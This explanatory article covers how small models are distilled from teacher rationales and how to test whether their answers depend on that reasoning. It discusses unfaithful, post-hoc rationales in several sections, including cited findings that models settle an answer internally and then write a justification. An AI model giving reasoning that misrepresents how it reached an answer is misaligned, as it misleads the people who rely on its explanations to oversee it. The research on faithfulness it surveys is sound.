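# Whether small models trained on explanations use their reasoning or only imitate it

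## How small models are trained on explanations

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general writing. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one task, each pairing an input with the desired output.

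Large models can do more than small ones, but they cost more to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed to serve a single model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at 350 gigabytes or more. Many uses therefore call for a smaller model, and one way to get one is distillation, in which a large model, the teacher, produces training examples for a small one, the student. In the simplest version, the teacher supplies only answers. From 2022 on, several groups also had the teacher write free-text explanations of why each answer was right, called rationales, and trained the student on these too. Students usually answer more accurately after this training, and developers now apply the same method to the much longer traces that reasoning models write before answering.

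The gain in accuracy does not show whether the student uses the reasoning it writes to reach its answers or has learned two separate skills, answering questions and writing plausible explanations. This depends partly on the format of the training examples, which determines what text the student can see when it answers.

### Why train on rationales at all

Hsieh and colleagues illustrate their method with a carpet problem. Jesse's room is 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. The floor measures 165 square feet, so she needs another 149 square feet to cover it. The student's target is the expression "(11 × 15) − 16", which a program then evaluates. The teacher's rationale is "Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet."

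A student trained only on questions and expressions has to infer from many examples that questions about floors call for multiplication, while a rationale gives it the rule directly. Hsieh and colleagues' main argument is that rationales provide task knowledge that a small model would otherwise need a lot of data to learn. But the carpet rationale covers only the area of the room. It leaves out the 16 square feet and the subtraction, so a student could reproduce it word for word and still have to work out the subtraction.

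An older motive for training on explanations is to make models rely less on surface patterns. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, studied natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, so a network can often guess the label without seeing the premise. Camburu and colleagues gave a network only the hypothesis and checked its first hundred outputs by hand. Its explanations were correct far less often than its labels. They took this as a reason to train on explanations, since surface cues help much less with writing an explanation than with guessing a label.

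Another reason to train models on explanations is to enable them to explain their outputs. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) observe that people are also black boxes, and that we cope by asking them to explain themselves. The researchers trained models to give explanations too.

These earlier projects relied on explanations from paid annotators, which are expensive and vary in quality. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues collected several thousand explanations for everyday-knowledge questions. Narang and colleagues later found that the explanation for the answer "cooties" was "american horror comedy film directed". A large model can write millions of explanations, and most of them at least stay on topic.

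### How the teacher writes them

Researchers get rationales from a teacher model by few-shot prompting, in which they place several worked examples before a new question and let the model continue the pattern. Hsieh and colleagues used about ten examples per task. *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used seven. The order of the parts within each example matters most.

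In chain-of-thought prompting, the teacher is given a question and writes a rationale before its answer. For the carpet problem, it would write the sentence about area and then the expression, and the researchers could check whether the expression equals 149. If the teacher ended with 11 + 15 − 16 instead, they could discard the whole output. Li and colleagues apply this filter, which they take from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and Goodman, 2022), where a model trains repeatedly on rationales it generated itself. When a rationale fails the check, its question stays in the training set, but the student trains only on the answer to that question.

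When an answer is easy to guess, a correct answer is weak evidence that the rationale is correct. *STaR* acknowledges that many poor rationales for yes-or-no questions reach the right answer by luck, and leaves filtering them out as an open problem.

The alternative is to show the teacher the right answer and ask for the reason, so that the order becomes question, answer, rationale. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts for the two methods from the same human explanations. For a question about what absorbs extra ink, the sentence "Blotters are designed to absorb liquids" comes before the answer in one prompt and after it in the other. Showing the answer produces a rationale for every question, including those the teacher would have got wrong, but the teacher may then be justifying an answer it could not have reached. Li and colleagues also tried a hybrid that keeps the chain-of-thought rationale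 when its answer is correct and otherwise uses the rationale written with the answer shown.

In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2023) gave the teacher the correct answer in the prompt, had it write a rationale ending in an answer, and still removed the outputs that ended wrongly. They compared a subset of rationales written with and without this hint and found that most of the benefit came from repairs to a single missing or mistaken step. This suggests that the teacher was not usually just copying the right answer onto the end of the same faulty reasoning.

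In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) sampled thirty rationales per question and filtered out those with wrong answers, which removed about 40 percent of the samples on one dataset and 45 percent on another. Hsieh and colleagues describe no filter. In their runs that used human labels, the student model could therefore be trained on the right answer to a question in one example and on a rationale for a different answer in another.

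### The questions

Six datasets recur in this work.

- CommonsenseQA, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, built from a graph of everyday concepts, has five-choice questions such as where one would not want a fox (in a hen house).
- OpenbookQA comes from Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, and has four-choice elementary science questions that join one of 1,326 listed facts, such as that metals conduct electricity, to common knowledge, such as that armor is metal.
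- StrategyQA, by Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, has yes-or-no questions that leave the intermediate steps for the solver to find: would a pear sink in water?
- e-SNLI is the inference task of Camburu and colleagues, with three labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral) and a human explanation for each pair of sentences.
- ANLI has the same three labels, but Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model.
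- SVAMP, from Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, has arithmetic word problems for grade four and below, reworded so that surface patterns help less; the target is an expression, as in the carpet problem.

Hsieh and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, e-SNLI, SVAMP and the first of ANLI's three rounds. Li, Chen and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenbookQA.

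### Five ways to lay out a training example

Most of the students are versions of T5, a Google model that takes in one text and produces another. Fine-tuning adjusts its parameters to lower a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the target text. For an input x and a target made of tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is

ℓ = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

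Each term in the loss scores the student's prediction of one token, given the input and the preceding part of the target. During training, that preceding part is always the correct text, even where the student would have written something else. The student can therefore learn to draw on a rationale's text when answering only if the rationale comes before the answer, in either the input or the target.

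The table shows the carpet problem in each arrangement. Q stands for the full text of the question.

| Arrangement | Input | Target | Text before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Q | (11 × 15) − 16 | Q |
| Rationale as extra input | Q Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. | (11 × 15) − 16 | Q and the rationale |
| Rationale-first | Q | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. | Q and the rationale |
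| Answer-first | explain Q | (11 × 15) − 16 explanation: Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. | Q |
| Two-task, first example | [label] Q | (11 × 15) − 16 | Q |
| Two-task, second example | [rationale] Q | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. | (no answer) |

Answer-only training is ordinary fine-tuning if people supplied the answers, and ordinary distillation if a teacher did.

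If the student takes the rationale as extra input, something has to write that rationale once the student is in use. Rajani and colleagues trained one model to write explanations from the question and its answer choices, and a second model to choose an answer with the explanation as added input. Others keep the large teacher running to write the rationales, but Hsieh and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of having a small model.

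A rationale-first student writes its own explanation and then the answer in a single output, as the models trained by Magister and colleagues do. If the explanation is bad, it is still in the model's context when the model generates the answer. Writing an explanation every time also takes longer than giving the answer alone.

Narang and colleagues trained T5 with the answer-first layout. In their running example, the target for a film review is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model explains its answer when the input begins with "explain" and otherwise gives only the label, so they could mix a few explained examples with many unexplained ones. Because the model writes from left to right, it finishes the answer before it starts the explanation.

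Conditioning the explanation on the label goes back to Camburu and colleagues, who used an older kind of network. A classifier predicted the label, and a separate component wrote the explanation, starting from the label as its first word. They also built the reverse, in which one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from it without the two input sentences. This reverse design makes the label depend more on the explanation than any later arrangement in the table does.

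Two-task training teaches one student model to produce the answer and the rationale as separate outputs. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with the prefix [label] and once with the prefix [rationale]. *Distilling step-by-step* (Hsieh and Lee, 2023) describes the prefixes as a way for the model to differentiate the two tasks. They are plain text at the start of the input, a method T5 already used for its own tasks. After training, a developer puts [label] before a new question, and the model answers without generating a rationale.

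The loss adds the two tasks together:

L = L_label + λ·L_rationale

L_label is the average of ℓ over all questions with the answer as target, L_rationale is the same average with the rationale as target, and λ sets how much the rationales count. Other work writes the sum as a mix:

L = α·L_label + (1 − α)·L_rationale

The two forms agree up to a constant factor when λ = (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.5, λ is 1 and the two losses count equally; with α = 0.1, the rationale loss counts nine times as much as the answer loss. Camburu and colleagues introduced α because an explanation has many words and a label has one, so the summed explanation loss would otherwise far outweigh the label loss. They settled on 0.6. The instructions for a copy of Hsieh and colleagues' code, on Ecosyste.ms' *Distilling Step-by-Step!* page, use the α form and recommend 0.5.

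### Three forms of the second task

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, gave names to two multi-task forms, and Li, Chen and colleagues added a third. All three keep the direct-answer task as it is. They differ in what the student writes when the prompt asks for reasoning. With the prefixes from above, the carpet problem becomes:

| Form | Target under [label] | Target under [rationale] |
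|---|---|---|
| MT-Re (reasoning) | (11 × 15) − 16 | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. |
| MT-Ra (rationalization) | (11 × 15) − 16 | The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. |
| MT-CoT (chain of thought) | (11 × 15) − 16 | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. |

The two-task student of Hsieh and colleagues has the MT-Re form. Hase and colleagues also put a task word before the input, which they say lets the model adapt its internal representation of the question to the task. This is convenient for training, but it also means the student can process the same question differently when answering and when explaining.

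In MT-Re, the answer and the rationale never occur in the same text, so training does nothing explicit to relate them. In MT-Ra, they occur together, but the answer comes first, so the student can use the answer to write the rationale but is never trained to use the rationale to reach the answer. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore added MT-CoT, which puts the rationale first, hoping the student would learn to derive the answer from it.

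A student trained with MT-CoT can answer directly or write a rationale first. For all three forms, Li and colleagues reported answers from the direct task, to keep the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning fair. Asked about Jesse's carpet in the direct task, the student writes "(11 × 15) − 16" straight after the question, with no sentence about area. Any help the rationales gave with that answer must have come through the parameters the two tasks share. The training setup alone is not enough to tell whether that help took the form of reasoning.

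## What it means for an answer to depend on reasoning

A two-task student's answer to the carpet question cannot come from a written rationale, but training on rationales may still have changed it. An internal computation about area may also feed both the answer and the rationale the student would write under the other prefix. "The model uses its reasoning" can refer to any of these three kinds of dependence, and a student can use its reasoning in one sense while only imitating it in another.

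A causal graph distinguishes the claims. It has an arrow from A to B if changing A while holding everything else fixed can change B. In the table, X is the question, R is the rationale, Y is the answer, H is the student's internal state as it processes the question, and D is its training data.

| Claim | Graph | What an experimenter changes | What "only imitates" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dependence | X → R → Y, usually with X → Y too | The written rationale | The answer stays the same when another rationale takes the place of the student's own |
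| Shared computation | X → H → Y and X → H → R | The internal state | Separate internal processes produce the answer and the rationale |
| Training effect | D → Y and X → Y | The training data | The student learned to write rationales, and its answers are what they would have been anyway |

### Changing the rationale by hand

Suppose a rationale-first student gets the StrategyQA question about whether a pear would sink in water. It writes "It is less dense than water" and answers no. The sentence would fit the answer just as well if the student had arrived at "no" from some other cue and then written a sentence to match.

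Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, state the problem formally. They define a faithful causal rationale as one that mediates the inference and has a genuine causal effect on the output. A spurious post-hoc rationale comes after the model has determined its answer, fits the question and that answer, and fails to reflect what actually produced it. For faithful rationales, the probabilities follow the chain X → R → Y:

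P(X, R, Y) = P(X) · P(R | X) · P(Y | R)

For spurious ones, the answer comes from the question and the rationale is fitted to both:

P(X, R, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) · P(R | X, Y)

This spurious form is just the chain rule of probability, so it can reproduce any pattern of questions, rationales and answers, including every pattern that a faithful model generates. Ye and colleagues call the two structures observationally equivalent. Collecting more examples, or keeping only those with correct answers, cannot tell them apart. (The equivalence does require the rationale to depend on the question as well as the answer. Ye and colleagues also draw the spurious case as the bare chain X → Y → R, but there a rationale could carry no information beyond "yes" or "no", and any sentence that mentions pears would rule it out.)

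An intervention can distinguish the faithful chain from the spurious structure. The experimenter keeps the question, replaces the student's rationale with another, such as "It is denser than water", and lets the student continue to an answer. The notation do(R = r) means that the experimenter set the rationale to r. In the faithful chain, the probability of an answer becomes P(Y | r), which changes with r. In the spurious structure, it stays at P(Y | X) regardless of r.

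The text dependence of an answer a on the choice between rationales r and r′ is therefore

P(Y = a | X, do(R = r)) − P(Y = a | X, do(R = r′))

The measure is 0 if the swap makes no difference and close to 1 if the swap turns a near-certain answer into a near-impossible one. *LIFT* (2025) makes the same comparison with logarithms of the probabilities, replacing one reasoning step at a time. On that scale, a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Both versions measure a student's response to a particular pair of rationales, and another pair may give a very different result.

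### The direct path and the path through the rationale

The question can also affect the answer without going through the rationale. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) separates direct from indirect effects with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, one would give a patient the drug but hold the aspirin at the amount the patient takes without it. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken with it.

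*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models, with the question in place of the drug and the reasoning in place of the aspirin. One question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Each version has its own rationale. Pairing the Vulcan question with the Neptune rationale measures the indirect effect, and pairing the Neptune question with the Vulcan rationale measures the direct effect.

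Let a student write rationale r for question x and r′ for question x′. With every rationale set by hand, the effects of the question on the probability of answer a are:

Total effect = P(a | x, r) − P(a | x′, r′)

Direct effect = P(a | x, r) − P(a | x′, r)

Effect through the rationale = P(a | x, r) − P(a | x, r′)

The last line is the text dependence for that pair. If the student generates different rationales across runs, each effect is an average over the rationales it would generate.

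The next table uses invented numbers. The two questions are whether a pear would sink in water and whether a stone would, and the rationales are "It is less dense than water" and "It is denser than water". The first four rows give the probability of answering no.

| | Student that follows its rationale | Student that mostly ignores it | Two-task student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear, "less dense" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
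| Pear, "denser" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Stone, "less dense" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Stone, "denser" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total effect | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Direct effect | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Effect through the rationale | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |

All three students usually get both questions right, so a benchmark would hardly distinguish them. They differ in the rows that pair a question with the wrong rationale. The two-task student scores zero because it has no written rationale to replace, so its probabilities stay the same. A score of zero doesn't show whether the student shares a computation between its two tasks or whether the rationales in its training data helped.

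For the student that follows its rationale, the direct effect (0.15) and the effect through the rationale (0.85) sum to 1.00, but the total effect is 0.90. They differ because swapping the rationale moves the probability by 0.85 when the question is about a pear but by only 0.75 when it is about a stone. Pearl proves that the total equals the direct effect plus the effect through the rationale measured from the opposite question, which gives 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90. In linear models the two effects always add up to the total without this correction, but language models are not linear. It therefore makes little sense to say that some percentage of an answer came from the rationale.

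A direct effect of the question on the answer is not in itself a defect. The carpet rationale leaves out the 16 square feet Jesse already has, so a student has to get that number from the question. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5 models to choose answers from human explanations, with and without the question. On one version of the explanations for CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 68.6 to 80.8 percent when the model also had the question. The faithful chain of Ye and colleagues has no arrow from the question to the answer, because the answer depends on the rationale alone.

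Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, also treat the pure chain as the ideal. They keep the question the same and either change the wording of the instructions or add a misleading hint, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Their version is easier to defend because neither change should affect the answer directly.

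### Dependence without written text

The training effect calls for an intervention on the training data:

P(Y = a | X, do(D = with rationales)) − P(Y = a | X, do(D = answers only))

Researchers train the same model twice, once with explanations and once with answers only, and keep everything else the same. If the answer-only version of the two-task student assigns "no" a probability of 0.80 on the pear question, the training effect is 0.12, while text dependence is still zero. The 0.12 may come from something the student learned about density or from a side effect of training on more text.

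Shared computation is harder to define, because a two-task student uses one set of parameters for both tasks even if it computes the answer and the rationale separately. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model could learn to label and to write rationales equally well without relying on shared information in those parameters. Shared computation means that altering the internal state that carries, say, the pear's density would change both the answer and the rationale.

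A related approach removes knowledge from the model's parameters. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) train a model to unlearn the information in one of its own reasoning steps, then check whether its answer changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the test as using the answer the model gives without writing any reasoning, so the idea also suits a two-task student.

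Text dependence and this parameter-based measure are different, but they tend to improve together. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to score better on one measure and then checked the others. Training toward text-editing scores improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training toward the unlearning score improved text-based scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenbookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Training toward one text-editing score improved another less consistently, in 45 of 72 cases on OpenbookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Inserting a mistake and paraphrasing a passage, for instance, seem to measure different properties, so a claim of text dependence should specify the edit.

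### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation's "faithfulness" as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process and its "plausibility" as how convincing people find it. They argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could see how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

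An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights coincide with right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In real models, Tutek and colleagues found that the steps whose removal changed the answer did not match well with the steps people found plausible.

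Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a trace may reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect. If a student writes "Area = length + width" and answers (11 + 15) − 16 because of that rule, its rationale is wrong but faithful. If another student writes "Area = length × width" but answers (11 × 15) − 16 only because carpet questions usually take that form, its rationale is correct and plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep the official answers out of tests of faithfulness. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail to match the model on some inputs.

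To test in practice whether a rationale is causal, Ye and colleagues convert it into a program, keep its logical structure, and put in the numbers from similar questions. They retain the rationale only if the program gives the correct answers to those questions. They argue that every faithful rationale must pass this test, but acknowledge that some unfaithful ones may pass too.

The argument depends on defining a faithful rationale as one whose procedure gives the right answer across a whole class of problems. Suppose a student finds the area of a 2-foot by 2-foot room by adding the sides. The answer, 4 square feet, is right, and the rationale describes exactly what the student did, but the same procedure gives the wrong area for most other rooms. A rationale can also pass the test without having been used. In the mathematical tasks, a Python interpreter runs the program, so a sound rationale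 passes whether or not the model relied on it. The test selects valid reasoning, and models given examples chosen this way answered more accurately, but it provides little evidence about how the model reached its original answer.

### Explanations written after the answer

When an answer-first student writes "negative explanation: the acting was terrible", changing the explanation cannot change the label before it, so text dependence is zero. The explanation may still be accurate if the remark about the acting in the input led the student to output "negative".

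In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to state whether its answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. The training labels described the model's behavior before this training, but its behavior then drifted. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions, although no label had described it. This required an extra loss term that kept the answers close to the original ones, and without it the explanations matched the old behavior better. With the term, internal changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, which is evidence that the two share computation.

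Ye and colleagues' wording allows a post-hoc rationale to be accurate, since they count it as spurious only if it fails to reflect what produced the answer. But their graphs don't distinguish accurate post-hoc rationales from inaccurate ones. In both cases, setting the rationale R by hand leaves the answer's distribution at P(Y | X), so editing the rationale can't show whether it is accurate.

### Students that follow any text

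Suppose the student that follows its rationale is also given "It is heavier than Tuesday" for the pear question, and its probability of answering no falls from 0.95 to 0.12. Its text dependence is 0.83 for the nonsense and 0.85 for the sentence about density. Both values meet the definition, and in a narrow sense the nonsense explains the answer faithfully. But these results don't show that the student uses the connection between density and sinking, so a sensible experiment compares a relevant change with an irrelevant one.

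High text dependence is not always desirable either. A student model that has learned that pears float has good reason to keep its answer when "It is denser than water" is inserted into its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) compared how much models used their traces with how they responded when a trace contradicted verified evidence, and found that the first did not indicate the second.

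Edits can also make the original reasoning seem more important than it was, because the model may reread the altered text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on chains of lookups among invented words. Editing a step produced the predicted new answer in 88.2 percent of cases. Replacing the internal activations at that step, while leaving the visible text unchanged, did so in 76.9 percent.

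### A common cause

A rationale-first student's internal state may already contain the answer before it writes the rationale. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on models' activations just before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer.

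If a model's internal state produces the answer and the rationale separately, the two will usually agree even though neither affects the other. Bao and colleagues describe such a model as explaining rather than reasoning. They found this pattern when GPT-3.5 added long numbers. Its accuracy was 78.2 percent with its own working, 76.8 percent with perfect working and 76.4 percent when digits in the working were replaced at random.

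Shared computation also has this graph, in which H leads to both the rationale R and the answer Y. If H contains the information that pears are less dense than water, the rationale states the grounds for the answer. But H may contain only the answer "no", picked up from the wording of the question, in which case the rationale justifies a guess. Shared computation therefore counts against imitation only if H contains the grounds for the answer and not just the answer.

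A student model's final answer can depend on its written reasoning even if the model had already computed an answer internally before writing. The student could start with "no", write a sentence that supports it, and then take its final answer from that sentence. Replacing the sentence would then change the final answer, even though the student wrote it to fit its early answer.

### Rationales that give away the answer

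Suppose an experimenter replaces the rationale "It is less dense than water, so the answer is no" with "It is denser than water, so the answer is yes", and the student's answer switches. The student could have switched just by copying the last word, without using the statement about density.

This is called label leakage, and it is common in good explanations. Hase and colleagues trained a T5 model to predict answers from explanations alone and estimated that human explanations leak the label about 85 percent of the time for CommonsenseQA and 97 percent for e-SNLI. They do not regard leakage as a flaw, since an explanation can give away the answer and still contain useful reasoning.

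To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the stated answer, an experimenter can change the reasoning and keep the answer, as in "It is denser than water, so the answer is no." If the student still answers no with probability 0.95, its answer does not depend on the reasoning for this pair, even if it depends strongly on the rationale as a whole. The separation is harder when the answer is only implied. "It is less dense than water" strongly implies that the pear floats, and an experimenter cannot remove that implication without removing the reasoning.

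## Whether answers and explanations share an internal computation

A two-task student answers the carpet question without writing the sentence about area, so the sentence cannot affect its answer. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that, by design, multi-task rationales have no effect on the decision.

This argument is correct about text dependence and needs no experiment. But the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, and training on rationales changes those weights. A student model that has learned to explain carpet problems may therefore process them differently even when it only has to answer.

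### How the rationale loss reaches the answer

T5 has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each word of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and refines it over many layers. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using those vectors at each step.

Suppose that midway through training the student gets the carpet question with the prefix [rationale]. The target begins "Area = length × width", but the student gives "length" a low probability after "Area =", so the loss is high. Working backward from this error through the decoder and into the encoder, the training procedure computes whether increasing or decreasing each weight would make the target more probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Some of these weights shape the vectors for "11 feet long" and "15 feet wide". Those vectors may come to mark the two numbers as sides of one rectangle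 if doing so helps the student produce the rationale. When the question next appears with the prefix [label], the same encoder weights process the same words, so the decoder may be more likely to write "11 × 15".

The effect of one such step on the answers can be approximated. Let θ stand for all the weights and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply a loss L rises with each weight, so the rationale loss moves the weights from θ to θ − ηλ∇L_rationale. For a small step, the answer loss then changes by about

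−ηλ (∇L_label · ∇L_rationale)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when similar changes to the weights reduce both losses, so a step that improves the explanations also improves the answers. When it is negative, the same step makes the answers worse.

The formula doesn't explain why the gradients agree. Both tasks may require computing the area of the room, or both may just require better vectors for words like "carpet". Hsieh and colleagues write only that learning to generate the reasoning steps could guide the model toward better answers.

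The prefix is a further complication. T5's encoder can mix information from it into every word's vector from the first layer on, so the vectors for "11 feet long" can differ between the two tasks.

### A network with two halves

Taken to the extreme, this makes it possible to build a student that does both tasks perfectly and shares nothing between them. Divide its internal units into an answering half f and an explaining half g, and let the prefix act as a switch:

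output = f(question) under [label], and g(question) under [rationale]

Such a switch is easy to make. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the prefix [rationale] adds a large negative number to the input of every unit in f, that half outputs zero, and [label] can do the same to g.

A silent unit also passes no error signal back, so the rationale loss never changes a weight in f. The dot product above is therefore zero, and the total loss splits into L_label(f) + λ·L_rationale(g). Training can minimize each term separately, which produces an ordinary answer-only student and an explanation writer in one model. The model's answers and rationales would usually agree, because both parts learned from the same questions and are usually right, but deleting g would not change any answer.

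A student with one half that answers and another that explains could score high on both tasks, so high scores are no evidence that the tasks share a computation. Changing the second task does not rule out this split either. In the MT-CoT form, the student writes a rationale and then an answer when given the [rationale] prefix, so the half that explains would also learn to answer questions.

Answering and explaining are unlikely to use completely separate computations. A T5 student starts from one set of pretrained weights that already processes English for many tasks, and there is no particular reason for fine-tuning to split it from the first layer up. A partial split is more plausible, in which both tasks use the same early layers to work out what the words mean but compute their outputs separately after that. Rationale training could then improve the answers by improving the early layers,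 even if the model calculated an area from two side lengths separately for each task, in different parts of the network. An accuracy gain larger than the random variation between training runs shows that the rationale loss changed weights the answers use, but not how far into the computation the sharing goes.

### Whether noise breaks both outputs at once

Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests for a link between a model's labels and its rationales. They ran both tests on T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, using e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. CoS-E contains explanations that Rajani and colleagues collected for CommonsenseQA. Version 1.0 has three answer choices per question, and version 1.11 has five.

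The first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words before they enter the encoder. If the same mechanism produces the label and the rationale, both should degrade at about the same noise level. A label that changes while the rationale stays good, or the reverse, would count against a strong link between them.

Measuring damage to a label is easy, but a rationale can change its wording and still be good. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore trained two more models to choose the answer, one from the question alone and one from the question with a human explanation. They gave the second model the noisy rationales and defined rationale quality as

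accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices were "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Up to a noise variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave explanations such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At a variance of 20, it no longer produced a proper label and gave the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30, it repeatedly produced "a indigestion".

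The averages followed the same pattern. On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew similar conclusions for the other two datasets.

This is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because a network with two separate halves, one for answers and one for explanations, could pass the same test. Both halves receive the same noisy words, so both would fail once "hamburger" is unrecognizable. Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the noise only to the joint model. A useful comparison would apply it to two separately trained T5 models, one that only answers and one that only explains. If these also broke down at noise levels between 15 and 20, the coincidence would reflect how much noise T5 can tolerate in general.

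The scoring method also links the two measurements. The model writes a label, then the word "explanation:", then the rationale. Under heavy noise it often failed to write that separator, so the researchers could not tell where the label ended and marked it wrong. Accuracy therefore fell to zero, which is below chance, and part of the steep drop may come from the broken output format. Rationale quality measures how much the rationale helps a second predictor reach the correct answer, so a sound explanation of a wrong label also scores badly. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from poor labels as well as poor rationales. Even without noise, the score on CoS-E v1.0 was −6.21 points, meaning the second predictor was less accurate with the model's explanations than with the question alone.

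The result is hard to apply to two-task students, mainly because it comes from an answer-first model. When such a model writes a rationale, it continues from text that already includes its label, so a garbled label can garble the rationale even if the two share no internal computation. This can't happen in a two-task student, because its label isn't in the text when it writes the rationale.

### Whether both outputs rely on the same words

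The other test, feature importance agreement, measures how much each input word matters to the label and to the rationale. For every input word, Wiegreffe and colleagues computed how strongly a tiny change in the word's vector would change the model's scores for the tokens it wrote. They summed these sensitivities separately over the label tokens and the rationale tokens, which gave two rankings of the input words.

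They then took the words that ranked highest for one output and measured what their removal did to the other:

1. Rank the words of each question by their importance to the rationale.
2. Replace the top 10, 20 or 30 percent with blanks, in both the training and the test questions.
3. Train a new model on the questions with blanks.
4. Compare its label accuracy with that of a model trained on questions with randomly chosen blanks.

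The researchers also ran the procedure in reverse, removing the words most important to the label and measuring rationale quality. Without retraining, a model might fail only because it has never seen blanks. The researchers first confirmed that removing an output's own top-ranked words hurt that output more than removing random words did.

On CoS-E v1.0, removing the words important to the rationale lowered label accuracy more than removing random words, but less than removing the words important to the label. On all three datasets, removing the words important to the label also worsened the rationales more than random removal did. Wiegreffe and colleagues required a clear difference in only one direction to report agreement, and they found one in both.

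A model that computed its answers and explanations separately would probably pass this test too. Answering the carpet question and explaining it both require "11", "15" and "feet", so any two competent systems will rank those words highly. The retraining step makes this problem worse because a fresh model produces the final scores. Those scores measure how much information the remaining words contain about the answer, and only the choice of words depends on the original model.

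Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation, and call the tests a sanity check. A failure would have been informative, because a label and a rationale that depend on quite different words probably don't share the same grounds. Even "necessary" may be too strong for the noise test. A rationale is much longer than a label and so has many more chances to go wrong, which means it could fail at a lower noise level even if both outputs came from the same internal state.

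### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

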